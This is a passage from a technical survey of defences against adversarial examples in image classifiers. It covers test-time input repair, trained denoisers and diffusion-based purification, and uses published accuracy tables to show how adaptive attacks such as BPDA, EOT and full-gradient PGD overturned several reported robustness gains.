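| 4 | 60.80% | 60.81% |
| 10 | 64.58% | 63.68% |

At λ = 4 the repair no longer helps, and at λ = 10 it slightly lowers accuracy. So an attack can keep the contrastive loss low and still fool the network on many images that the repair fails to correct. But the attack on the classifier also gets weaker as λ rises. Mao et al. concluded that the attacker does best to ignore the defence (λ = 0), and used that setting for their main results. Shi et al. and Tsai et al. reached similar conclusions.

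The flaw is that this formula evaluates the classification loss on the attacked image, although the defence classifies the repaired one. If R(x̃) is the repaired image, the attacker's real goal is to maximise

L_cls(R(x̃), y)

This goal does not require a low self-supervised loss. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the repaired image, however far the repair lowers the loss. Using part of the perturbation to lower L_aux weakens the attack for no clear benefit.

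Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine test-time defences, seven of which change the input. They used the original code where it was available, checked that it gave roughly the published accuracy under the original attacks, and then looked for the attack best suited to each defence. Most of these attacks used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with BPDA or EOT where needed. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the seven input-changing defences.

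| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Same network without it | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, consistency task | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Contrastive reverse attack | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
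| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

AID-purifier and ATLD+ use the same method with a different loss. Each trains a discriminator to tell clean images from attacked ones, then changes the input until the discriminator classifies it as clean. Of the seven defences, none of the four that started from a robust network raised its accuracy, and the only ones that did started from a network with little or no robustness.

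Croce and colleagues first tested SOAP on FGSM images transferred from the undefended network and measured 54.5% accuracy, close to the published result. They then used BPDA, computing the gradient of the classification loss at the images the repair produced and applying it to the attacked input. They averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images rather than using only the final one, which pushes the whole path of the repair towards a wrong class. After 1,000 steps of this attack, accuracy was 3.7%. Ma and colleagues later reported almost the same accuracy, 3.6%, under BPDA for a search with the self-supervised loss alone.

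The contrastive method rests on a robust network, so it had less to lose. Croce and colleagues' successive tests show where its apparent gain came from:

| Attack | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack images transferred from the network without repair | 67.0% |
| APGD images transferred at full strength | 63.9% |
| APGD on the whole defence, with BPDA and EOT | 58.4% |
| The same without EOT, with the random numbers fixed | 56.4% |

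The 3.1-point drop from the first row to the second comes from replacing AutoAttack's many unchanged images with the most damaging ones found. An attack that takes the repair into account lowers accuracy by another 5.5 points. The test used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512 to fit on one processor. The smaller batches may have weakened the defence, although the transfer results matched the published ones.

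The released code also takes its comparison images from the same attacked batch. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that used separate images hidden from the attacker, a change that should have favoured the defender. With these images, the repair gave no gain even under transfer attacks. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from the other attacked images in the batch, which a defender with a single input would not have.

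### Why transfer attacks overstated the gains

To make a transferred perturbation, the attacker finds a point in the ε-ball where the network without the repair makes a mistake, but does not check nearby points. The defence then moves the image, and even a badly aimed move may take it out of the region where the mistake occurs. Accuracy can therefore rise even if the repair has recovered nothing of the clean sample. An attacker who accounts for the repair looks for an input that the network still misclassifies after the repair.

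Iterative repair also makes the right attack hard to compute. Gradients may vanish or explode over many steps, and replacing the whole search with the identity becomes a worse approximation as the search gets longer. If the repair uses random views, each gradient is also noisy. An attack may then fail for numerical reasons, which looks like robustness.

The original papers contain some warning signs. Single-step FGSM did slightly more damage to SOAP than 20-step PGD, although PGD searches the same ball more thoroughly. AutoAttack was the strongest attack on Mao and colleagues' networks without repair and the weakest with it. DRAM's results on the adversarially trained classifier show a similar reversal. Repair raised accuracy from 16.08% to 24.84% under AutoAttack, but only from 20.38% to 23.21% under PGD. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence were also weaker than those designed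 without it, when they should have been at least as strong.

Croce and colleagues recommend transferring high-loss images even when the original attack failed, and adding attacks that use only the system's outputs. For white-box tests, they advise attacking the complete defence, trying several approximations for its gradient, and either averaging over its randomness or holding it fixed. No one appears to have published an independent test of this kind for DRAM, so the evidence for its gains comes from transfer attacks and from an attack that evaluates the classifier before the repair.

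Computation is another obstacle. SOAP's search uses five steps, eleven budgets and two views, so it takes 110 forward and backward passes for each image. Shi and colleagues called the extra time "practically negligible per sample", but Croce and colleagues found that inference took 518 times as long as it did for the same network without repair. Ma and colleagues measured 0.69 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. An adaptive attack has to run the repair again at every step, so proper testing takes a lot of computation.

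Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, provided that researchers test them with adaptive attacks and weigh any gain against the extra computation. They suggest that this computation could even become an advantage if a defence forced the attacker to use more of it than the defender.

### Later versions

Recent methods still repair the input by minimising a loss, but they change the loss. Ma and colleagues argue that a self-supervised loss alone corrects the image too little because it ignores the classifier's output, so their method, REAL, adds the entropy steps described earlier. On an undefended network, adding such steps to the contrastive repair raised the worst accuracy across five transferred attacks from 16.01% to 29.82%, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.94% to 64.92%. With SOAP, the full method took about 3 seconds per image, and BPDA still removed most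 of its robustness.

FeConDefense, another extension of the contrastive method, adds a feature consistency loss. According to Morimoto and colleagues, it works only against gradient-based attacks, and there is little information about its accuracy on unattacked images.

The best result under an attack on the repair comes from *PurSAMERE* (2026), which minimises the expected reconstruction error. Its search is sharpness-aware, meaning that it prefers images whose neighbours also have a low error over those at the bottom of a narrow dip. A 20-step BPDA attack on CIFAR-10 gave these results for three purification strengths:

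| Purification strength | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

Stronger purification removes more of the attack but also damages clean images more, as expected from the three-part split of the signal. It may also make BPDA less accurate, because the purified image can move further from the input at which the attacker applies the gradient. Some of the rise from 48.17% to 69.08% could therefore be due to a weaker attack. With 200 BPDA steps at the highest purification strength, accuracy was 67.9% under an ℓ∞ attack and 84.6% without one. The 67.9% is far above SOAP's 3.7% but below the 74.97% of the best fixed network under AutoAttack.

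## Denoisers trained to restore clean features

Searching for a new reference for every input can take hundreds of times as long as classifying the input. A denoiser moves most of this computation into training. It is a neural network D that turns the observed input x̃ into a surrogate reference x̂ = D(x̃) in one pass. The defender trains it on images whose clean versions are available, usually together with attacked copies made for training.

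### What a denoiser learns

In use, the denoiser has only x̃, so its output is a guess based on the training images. If the loss is the squared pixel error, the best possible guess is

D(x̃) = E[x | x̃]

the average of all clean images that could have led to x̃ in training. Each one counts according to how common it is and how often the training attack turns it into x̃, so the guess depends on the attack.

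Suppose a pixel value of 108 in the training images came from a clean value of 100 nine times out of ten and from 116 otherwise. The best guess for the clean value is then 101.6. If a new attack mostly lowers such pixels from 116, the guess is usually off by 14.4, although the attack moved the pixel by only 8. A loss that compares features depends on the training attack in the same way.

### Autoencoders trained on clean images

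Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, avoided this dependence by training without attacked images. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and minimised

average over clean images of ‖x − D(x)‖²

They expected an autoencoder that had learned only natural images to move an attacked image closer to a natural one.

However, if D simply copied its input, it would have zero loss and leave every attack intact, so something other than the loss has to prevent copying. MagNet's autoencoder for MNIST shrinks the image and enlarges it again, and the one for CIFAR-10 trains on slightly noisy images. *NCIS* (Cha, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary convolutional denoiser trained on clean images reproduced its inputs almost perfectly, including the adversarial perturbation. The NCIS method instead predicts each small patch only from its surroundings, much like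 the donut filter described earlier.

MagNet also rejects suspicious-looking inputs, and Meng and Chen count a rejected attack as a correct decision. By this measure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 76.3% and 100% for ten attacks aimed only at the classifier, while clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The 100% came from a large FGSM attack and the 76.3% from a much smaller iterative one. Large perturbations are easier to reject, so the high figures are a poor measure of how well the autoencoder restores the clean sample.

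### Why a small pixel error can leave a large feature error

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained two denoisers to minimise the pixel error ‖D(x̃) − x‖₁ on pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images. One was an autoencoder with a narrow middle, and the other was a U-net, which also passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. The table shows the results for the Inception v3 classifier under attacks of up to 16/255.

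| Denoiser | Pixel error, clean | Pixel error, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0150 | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 13.8% |

The U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy under attack was slightly lower than without a denoiser. The autoencoder's images were more than twice as far from the clean ones, yet accuracy was 23 points higher. The autoencoder's pixel error was the same with and without an attack, which suggests that most of the error came from its own blurring and that less of the attack remained.

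For a small remaining pixel error r = x̂ − x, the feature error is approximately

z(x̂) − z(x) ≈ J · r

where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixels. The result depends on the direction of r as well as its size. Suppose a perturbation has a part of size 1 that the network multiplies by 20 and a part of size 3 that it multiplies by 0.5. If both the parts and their effects are at right angles, the pixel error is 3.16 and the feature error is 20.06. A denoiser that removes only the larger part reduces the pixel error to 1, but the feature error is still 20.

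Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. For 30 attacked images, they measured the relative error ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖ at successive layers l of the classifier. The error that remained after denoising with the U-net grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the error of the attacked images and much higher than the error caused by random noise.

### Matching the classifier's features

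Liao and colleagues therefore kept the U-net but changed the loss to

‖f_l(D(x̃)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Training updates the denoiser and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. One version applies this loss to the last convolutional layer, another applies it to the class scores, and a third uses the ordinary classification loss with the true label.

| What the loss compares | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
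|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| Prediction and true label | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The second row's loss directly limits the reference error. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each channel, and the classifier averages each grid into one feature zᵢ. If a grid has S positions, then

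Σᵢ eᵢ ≤ (1/S) · ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

because the error of an average cannot exceed the average of the errors. Matching class scores gives no such guarantee, since many changes in the features leave the scores the same. The true-label loss constrains the features even less, since it doesn't use the clean sample at all.

At 16/255, accuracy rises from the second row to the fourth as the loss ties the features less closely to their clean values. A defence that compares features might still do better with the denoiser trained to match the last convolutional layer, even though that denoiser is the least accurate of the three under attack.

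The score-matching denoiser's images had more pixel noise than the attacked images. The denoiser removed part of the attack but also added changes that made the images easier to classify. At the top layer, the denoiser's relative error was close to that of random noise, so an image can be a good reference for features even if its pixels don't resemble the clean sample's.

These results apply to the kinds of attack used in training. Liao and colleagues trained on 210,000 images attacked with FGSM or an iterative version of it, and tested with the same two methods. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, later trained this type of denoiser on CIFAR-10 with Carlini–Wagner attacks. It reached 90.8% accuracy under another attack designed to change the image as little as possible, but only 53.1% under PGD at 8/255. Minimising the reference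 error on one kind of attack therefore doesn't ensure a small error on another.

### Training attacks that need no labels

To cover more attacks, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, generate training images by changing the features as much as possible:

maximise ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖ over x̃, with ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

F is a middle layer of VGG, an older ImageNet classifier. The attack doesn't need a label, so it can't leak label information. It starts from random noise because the distance is at its minimum when x̃ = x, so starting there would give the attack no direction to follow.

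Their denoiser, the neural representation purifier (NRP), minimises

‖F(D(x̃)) − F(x)‖ + 0.01 · ‖D(x̃) − x‖₂ + 0.005 · L_adv

The first term is the mean absolute feature error. The last term encourages realistic texture and comes from a second network trained to distinguish purified images from clean ones. Training used 25,000 unlabelled photographs. Without the feature term, the purifier did not converge to anything useful. NRP has no direct connection from input to output, because one could carry the attack into the purified image.

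Because the loss does not depend on the classifier being protected, one purifier can protect many networks. However, the loss limits error only in VGG's middle layer, so the protected classifier's features may still be wrong.

NRP generalised better than Liao and colleagues' denoiser in Naseer and colleagues' tests. Both defended the same adversarially trained network against attacks transferred from a group of other networks. FGSM attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time against the earlier denoiser and 3.7% against NRP. A stronger attack designed to transfer well succeeded 82.6% of the time against the earlier denoiser and 31.9% against NRP.

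Zhou and colleagues' class activation feature denoiser (CAFD) uses a similar attack on the classifier's last convolutional features. One version multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class before measuring the distance, so errors in features with little weight add little to the distance. The other version adds the distance between the unweighted features to the distance between the two sets of weights. The weights change only when the predicted class changes, so the second term gives no useful gradient for training. This version is therefore ordinary feature matching with a small term for realistic texture.

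The second version was also more accurate. With a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10, it reached 91.1% accuracy on clean images, 87.2% under PGD and 88.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 64.4% under an attack that moves pixel intensity around the image. Protection also dropped sharply when the perturbation limit rose above about 12/255; the limit in training was 8/255.

NRP and CAFD both train on attacks that maximise the feature distance of x̃, not on attacks against the denoiser itself. An attacker who knew the defence would instead maximise the feature distance of D(x̃), which can require a very different perturbation.

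### Attacks through the denoiser

An attacker can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one longer network, as Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, point out for MagNet. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the observed input is

∇L(x̃) = J_Dᵀ · ∇L(x̂)

where J_D is the matrix of D's derivatives. Ordinary backpropagation computes it exactly, so the attacker avoids the long chain of gradients that makes iterative repair hard to attack.

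Meng and Chen found this weakness themselves. When the attacker knew which autoencoder was in use, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% for seven of the eight autoencoders and 0.1% for the eighth. They proposed picking one of the eight at random, which raised accuracy to about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight and accuracy is about 93% otherwise.

But an attacker can target many autoencoders at once. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled all of them and their detectors. The resulting images fooled separately trained copies of MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 0.30 to 0.45, and 0.45 is about a quarter of the largest L2 size an 8/255 attack can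 have.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a denoiser trained on FGSM images. Its restored images were an average distance of 5.8 from the clean ones, compared with 4.3 for the attacked images. An adaptive attack can therefore make the surrogate a worse reference than the observed input.

Liao and colleagues' denoiser also failed completely. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) applied PGD to the denoiser and classifier together, without any special technique. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, a quarter of the largest in the original tests, and the attacker could make the network choose any target class. Liao and colleagues had called their tests "white-box", but acknowledged in a footnote that the attacker did not know about the denoiser.

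Zhou and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on CAFD. Its accuracy was 48.8% under 20-step PGD with BPDA, which only approximates the defence's gradient. Accuracy fell to 4.8% when PGD used the exact gradient of the whole system, so the approximation had overstated the defence's accuracy about tenfold.

### How robust is the neural representation purifier?

Naseer and colleagues also used BPDA in the test that produced NRP's best-known result. They attacked a ResNet-152 classifier on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ten-step PGD aimed at a random wrong class with perturbations of up to 16/255. The defence added random noise before purification.

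| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.31% | 0.66% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% |
| NRP with random noise | 73.5% ± 1.5 | 63.0% ± 2.0 |

NRP took 28 hours to train on 4 GPUs, compared with 52 hours on 128 GPUs for the adversarially trained network. But the 63.0% figure is probably much too high. NRP is differentiable, so the attacker could have used its exact gradient. A random target class is also harder to reach than just any wrong class, and Naseer and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the random noise.

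In a second test, Naseer and colleagues trained substitute purifiers, used BPDA to craft adversarial images through them, and then tested those images against NRP. The attacks succeeded 16% to 30% of the time on six classifiers, compared with 48% to 78% for an ordinary transfer attack on the same classifiers without NRP. The attacks depended on both BPDA and how closely the substitutes matched the real purifier.

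Cha and colleagues found much lower accuracy even when the attacker ignored the purifier. Under ten-step untargeted PGD at 16/255, ResNet-152 had 10.71% accuracy with NRP and 6.20% without it. Blurring the image seven times gave 44.92%. Accuracy with NRP was 55.58% under a PGD attack that limited the L2 size of the perturbation. Cha and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the random noise may explain some of the gap between 10.71% and 63.0%. Still, an attacker with less knowledge should not do more damage, so 63.0% is unlikely to be the worst case.

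Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. Hwang and colleagues combined NRP with an undefended classifier and measured 70.95% accuracy on clean images, 41.02% under PGD, and 6.60% under a version of PGD that accumulates gradients from earlier steps. These attacks appear to have targeted the classifier alone. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) also reports a transfer attack that consistently succeeds more often than earlier attacks against networks protected by NRP.

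Independent studies have been devoted to adaptive attacks on MagNet and on Liao and colleagues' denoiser, but no one appears to have published one on NRP. Given CAFD's results under an exact-gradient attack, NRP's accuracy under such an attack could be close to zero.

### Newer denoisers

*FlowPure* (2025) also learns from pairs of attacked and clean images, but moves the input gradually along a learned path instead of mapping it in one pass. The version trained on these pairs fully preserves clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and works well when the attacker does not account for the purifier. For adaptive attacks, the paper recommends a variant based on Gaussian noise, which does not depend on a particular training attack.

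Most recent work uses generative models instead of one-pass denoisers. *NADD* (2026) adds large amounts of noise and removes it with a diffusion model. It reports 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which it describes as a record for purification. This is another reason to doubt NRP's 63.0%, although the attack settings may differ.

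## Diffusion models as reference generators

A one-pass denoiser removes the kinds of attack that appeared in its training set. A diffusion model trains on clean images with random noise added, so it doesn't depend on any particular attack. To purify an image, the defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation and then runs the model to remove the noise. The result usually lies further from the clean sample than the attacked image does, which counts against using it as a surrogate reference, even though it looks natural and often gets the right label.

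### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. A diffusion model divides the path from an image to pure noise into steps, typically 1,000. DiffPure goes only as far as step t, which takes a single calculation:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x̃ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. At t = 100, the value used for CIFAR-10, the usual noise schedule lowers the image's contrast by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 colour steps, five times the attacker's limit of 8.

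The defender then works back to step 0. At each step, a neural network N predicts the noise in the current image, and the defender subtracts a small part of it:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · N(xₜ, t) ] + τₜ · n′

In this formula, αₜ is the ratio of ᾱₜ to ᾱₜ₋₁, and n′ is fresh noise of strength τₜ. The image at step 0 is the surrogate x̂. Nie and colleagues solve a continuous version of the same process.

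If t is too small, part of the attack survives, and if it is too large, the noise also erases the content of the image and the model may fill in a different object. Nie and colleagues prove a result about each problem. For the first, they show that as t increases, the distribution of noisy attacked images moves closer to that of noisy clean images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This result applies to whole collections of images, so it doesn't guarantee that a purified image of a cat resembles the original or even still shows a cat.

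The other result applies to a single image. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ

where δ is the attacker's perturbation and γ grows with t. C depends mainly on the number of colour values, and Cₛ on the size of the model's corrections. At t = 0 the bound equals the size of the attack, and it only rises from there. It is a reason to keep t small, but it never guarantees that the surrogate is closer to the clean sample than the observed input is. The bound is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at t = 100, the second term alone is about 13 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack has an L2 size of about 1.

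Nie and colleagues inspected examples and wrote that the purified images "match the clean images". They did not need an exact match, because DiffPure only classifies the purified image.

### Distance from the true clean image

Liu and Wei tested the claim. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255, purified them with t = 100, and measured how far the results were from the clean originals. They compared three ways of running the diffusion model. DDPM, the standard one, adds noise and then removes it with the random steps described above. The reverse-only version skips the initial noise and denoises the observed input directly. DDIM adds no fresh noise while denoising.

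| Sampler | L2 distance, before → after | Largest change to a colour value | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. It fell with all three samplers, so the extra distance is not just an effect of measuring pixel by pixel. With DDPM, the largest change to a colour value grew from 8 to about 81 out of 255.

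During purification, the distance rises and then partly falls. With DDPM, the added noise moved the image to a distance of about 9, and denoising reduced that to about 3.6. The model therefore removes most of the noise the defender added but doesn't return the image to its starting point. On ImageNet, with a larger model and t = 150, the distance went from 3.5 to 61 and then down to 17.7.

The attack has little effect on how far the purified image ends up from the original. When Liu and Wei replaced it with uniform random noise of the same size, purification increased the distance from 1.004 to 3.598, almost the same as under PGD. Purification reduced the distance only when the noise was much larger, from 4.015 to 3.823 for noise of up to 32/255 and from 16.05 to 9.31 for noise of up to 128/255. DiffPure can bring a very noisy image closer to the original, but the perturbations in the standard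 test are too small for it to do so.

### The closest reference gives the least protection

The table gives Liu and Wei's CLIP distances for more noise levels. Each value is the change in an attacked image's distance from its clean original after DDPM purification. Robust accuracy is measured under an attack that uses the same random numbers as the defence. The compression rates are for small random perturbations.

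| Steps t | Compression rate | Change in CLIP distance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | −0.0285 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | −0.0249 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | −0.0082 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | +0.0162 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | +0.0330 | 35.3% |

Protection improves as the image moves further from the clean one, and the other samplers show the same pattern. With the reverse-only version, for example, 10 steps reduced the CLIP distance by 0.0456 and gave 0.6% accuracy, while 150 steps increased it by 0.0272 and gave 43.0%. A defender who chose t by minimising the distance to stored clean images would therefore pick one of the weakest defences.

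However, CLIP's features differ from the classifier's. The attacker computes the perturbation to change the classifier's features, and CLIP's may respond mainly to the fine grain that the perturbation adds. Removing some of this grain could bring the image closer to the clean image in CLIP's features while leaving the classifier's features almost as wrong as before. That is probably what happens at t = 10, where the classifier still mislabels 99.9% of the purified images. The image from t = 150 could even be the better reference in the penultimate features. Testing this would require measuring the reference error in those features for each value of t.

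### A stable but displaced reference

A purifier moves images away from their originals, yet it makes the classifier more robust. Liu and Wei attribute this to the way it draws neighbouring images together. They took many randomly perturbed versions of one clean image, at an average L2 distance of 1.004 from their centre, and purified all of them with the same random numbers. The purified images formed a much tighter group, with a radius of 0.241, centred on the anchor point, which is the purified clean image.

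When the random numbers also varied, the group's radius grew to 3.282. The random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance as the perturbations. With the random numbers fixed, attacked and unattacked versions of an image therefore produce nearly the same surrogate. But that surrogate is several times further from the clean image than the attacked image was, and it changes with each new set of random numbers.

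These figures give a rough estimate of how close averaging could get to the clean image. The purified images' mean squared distance from the clean image is their squared spread plus the squared displacement of their average. Here the total is about 3.6² ≈ 13 and the squared spread is about 3.28² ≈ 10.8, so the average is displaced by about √2.2 ≈ 1.5. Liu and Wei also found a mean correlation of 0.22 between the directions in which different random draws moved the same image, which implies a displacement of about 1.7. Even the average of a very large number of purified copies would therefore be further from the clean image than the attacked image, which is about 1.1 away.

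The compression comes mostly from denoising. Adding noise shrinks differences between images by no more than about 10%. Each denoising step then moves the image towards more probable images, more strongly in directions where natural images vary little. Liu and Wei illustrate this with Gaussian data. If the variance in some direction is v, a step of size h multiplies a perturbation in that direction by 1 − h/v. With h = 0.001, 20 steps leave 12% of the perturbation if v = 0.01 and 98% if v = 1.

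Natural images vary freely in only a few directions. Liu and Wei cite an estimate of about 45 for ImageNet, whose images have well over 100,000 colour values. Most perturbations therefore shrink, but one that imitates a natural variation, such as a change in an animal's markings, can survive. An adaptive attacker has a reason to look for such perturbations.

The compression rate also predicts robust accuracy fairly well. Each image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. If the purifier shrinks every attack to about a fifth of its size, the attacker succeeds only on images where the reduced perturbation still fools the classifier. Liu and Wei measured these smallest perturbations around the anchor points and predicted accuracies of 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for the reverse-only version (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%). The first two predictions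 were too high, perhaps because the rate is an average over random perturbations and attackers can find directions that shrink less.

A defender can estimate this rate from stored clean images and random noise, without running an attack. The rate describes how much of a perturbation the surrogate is likely to retain, but it does not measure how far the anchor point has moved.

### Calibrating the signal and handling the randomness

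The displacement of the anchor point is the main difficulty for a defence that compares features. This displacement is the shift b in the three-part split of the signal. The defender can measure it in advance on stored clean images, using the same model and the same t. Dividing each feature's signal by its typical value on those images would keep features that DiffPure always disturbs from dominating the result.

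Judging by the pixel distances, the shift could be several times larger than the attack's effect. The ratio may be smaller in the features, because an attacker chooses a direction to which the classifier is very sensitive, whereas the purifier's changes are not aimed at the classifier. Purification still alters some predictions. In Liu and Wei's tests, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 85.8%. A detector that flagged every input whose predicted class changed would therefore raise false alarms on at least 9% of clean images.

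The defender also has to decide whether to fix the random numbers. Fixing them makes the signal reproducible and keeps the surviving part of the attack small, but it doesn't reduce the shift. Subtracting the average shift over many clean images removes only the part those images share. An attacker who learns the numbers can also attack the exact function the defender uses.

Drawing new random numbers for each input makes the attack harder to compute. In Liu and Wei's tests, perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and accuracy was 77.4% when they computed the attack with one draw and tested it with another. But the same unattacked image may then pass the detector on one run and fail on the next.

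A third option is to average the features of M purified copies:

(1/M) · Σₖ z(Pₖ(x̃))

where Pₖ is the purifier with the k-th set of random numbers. With 16 copies, the random part of the shift falls to about a quarter of its size, while the average displacement stays the same. The computation also grows 16-fold. On an A100 processor, one CIFAR-10 image takes DiffPure 3.9 seconds, so 16 copies would take about a minute unless the defender ran them in parallel.

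Averaging over many draws in the defence also helps the attacker, because EOT's averaged gradient is then nearly the right one to use. Liu and Wei point out that it is the wrong one if the defence uses a single draw. With 15 samples, the EOT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one computed for the actual draw.

### Robust accuracy from 70.64% to 23.7%

DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen as attacks have improved. Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% under AutoAttack, more than five points above the best adversarially trained networks in their comparison. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation instead of storing every denoising step in memory. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

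Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. The attacker removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left accuracy at 63.60%, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

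Liu and Wei backpropagated through all the steps, which took ten days on one processor. The table compares the main results, all for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier at 8/255.

| Test | Attack | Gradients | Random numbers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | Unknown to attacker | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA with EOT | Identity in place of purifier | Unknown | 81.45% |
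| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint | Unknown | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Fewer, larger steps | Unknown | 46.84% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD | Full | Unknown | 71.9% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD with EOT | Full | Unknown | 59.3% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD | Full | Known | 23.7% |

The drop from 46.84% to 23.7% does not measure the value of hiding the random numbers, because the two tests differ in other ways. Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps and 20 EOT samples on 512 images. Liu and Wei used 40 steps, with 15 samples where they applied EOT, on 1,000 images and with a different diffusion model. In Liu and Wei's setup, accuracy was 59.3% when the attacker had to average over the randomness and 23.7% when the attacker knew it. The 59.3% would probably have been lower with more steps and samples.

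For a deployed classifier, 46.84% is the more relevant result, because Croce and colleagues' threat model hides the state of the random number generator. For judging a surrogate reference, 23.7% is more informative, because hiding the random numbers raises accuracy by making the attack harder to compute, without bringing the reference closer to the clean sample.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

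DiffPure uses the same t for every input, although a clean image needs no purification. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier labelled an image of a dog "frog" after purification at t = 100 but "dog" after purification at t = 60. The paper's method, SSNI, chooses t separately for each image.

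It relies on the score, the gradient of the log-probability that a diffusion model assigns to an image. The score tends to be larger for images that are far from the clean data, and Sun and colleagues found that its size grows with the strength of the attack. They average the score over several small noise levels, take its length S, and set

t(x̃) = (t* + b₀) / (1 + exp(−(S − μ)/κ))

where t* is the usual setting, μ is the average length for 5,000 clean images, κ controls how sharply t responds, and b₀ allows values above t*. An image with exactly the average clean score gets half the maximum noise.

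On CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29%. Accuracy under PGD with EOT barely changed, rising from 47.98% to 48.63%, although the attack took the choice of t into account. On ImageNet at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 68.23% to 70.25% and robust accuracy from 30.34% to 33.66%. SSNI adds about half a second per CIFAR-10 image.

For a consistency signal, adding less noise to clean inputs should mean a smaller shift and fewer false alarms. But calibration becomes more complicated because the shift now depends on the score. Clean images mostly receive light purification, so the defender can't use them to estimate the shift for an attacked image that receives more. The defender would need to calibrate separately for each range of t.

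### Keeping the reference near the input

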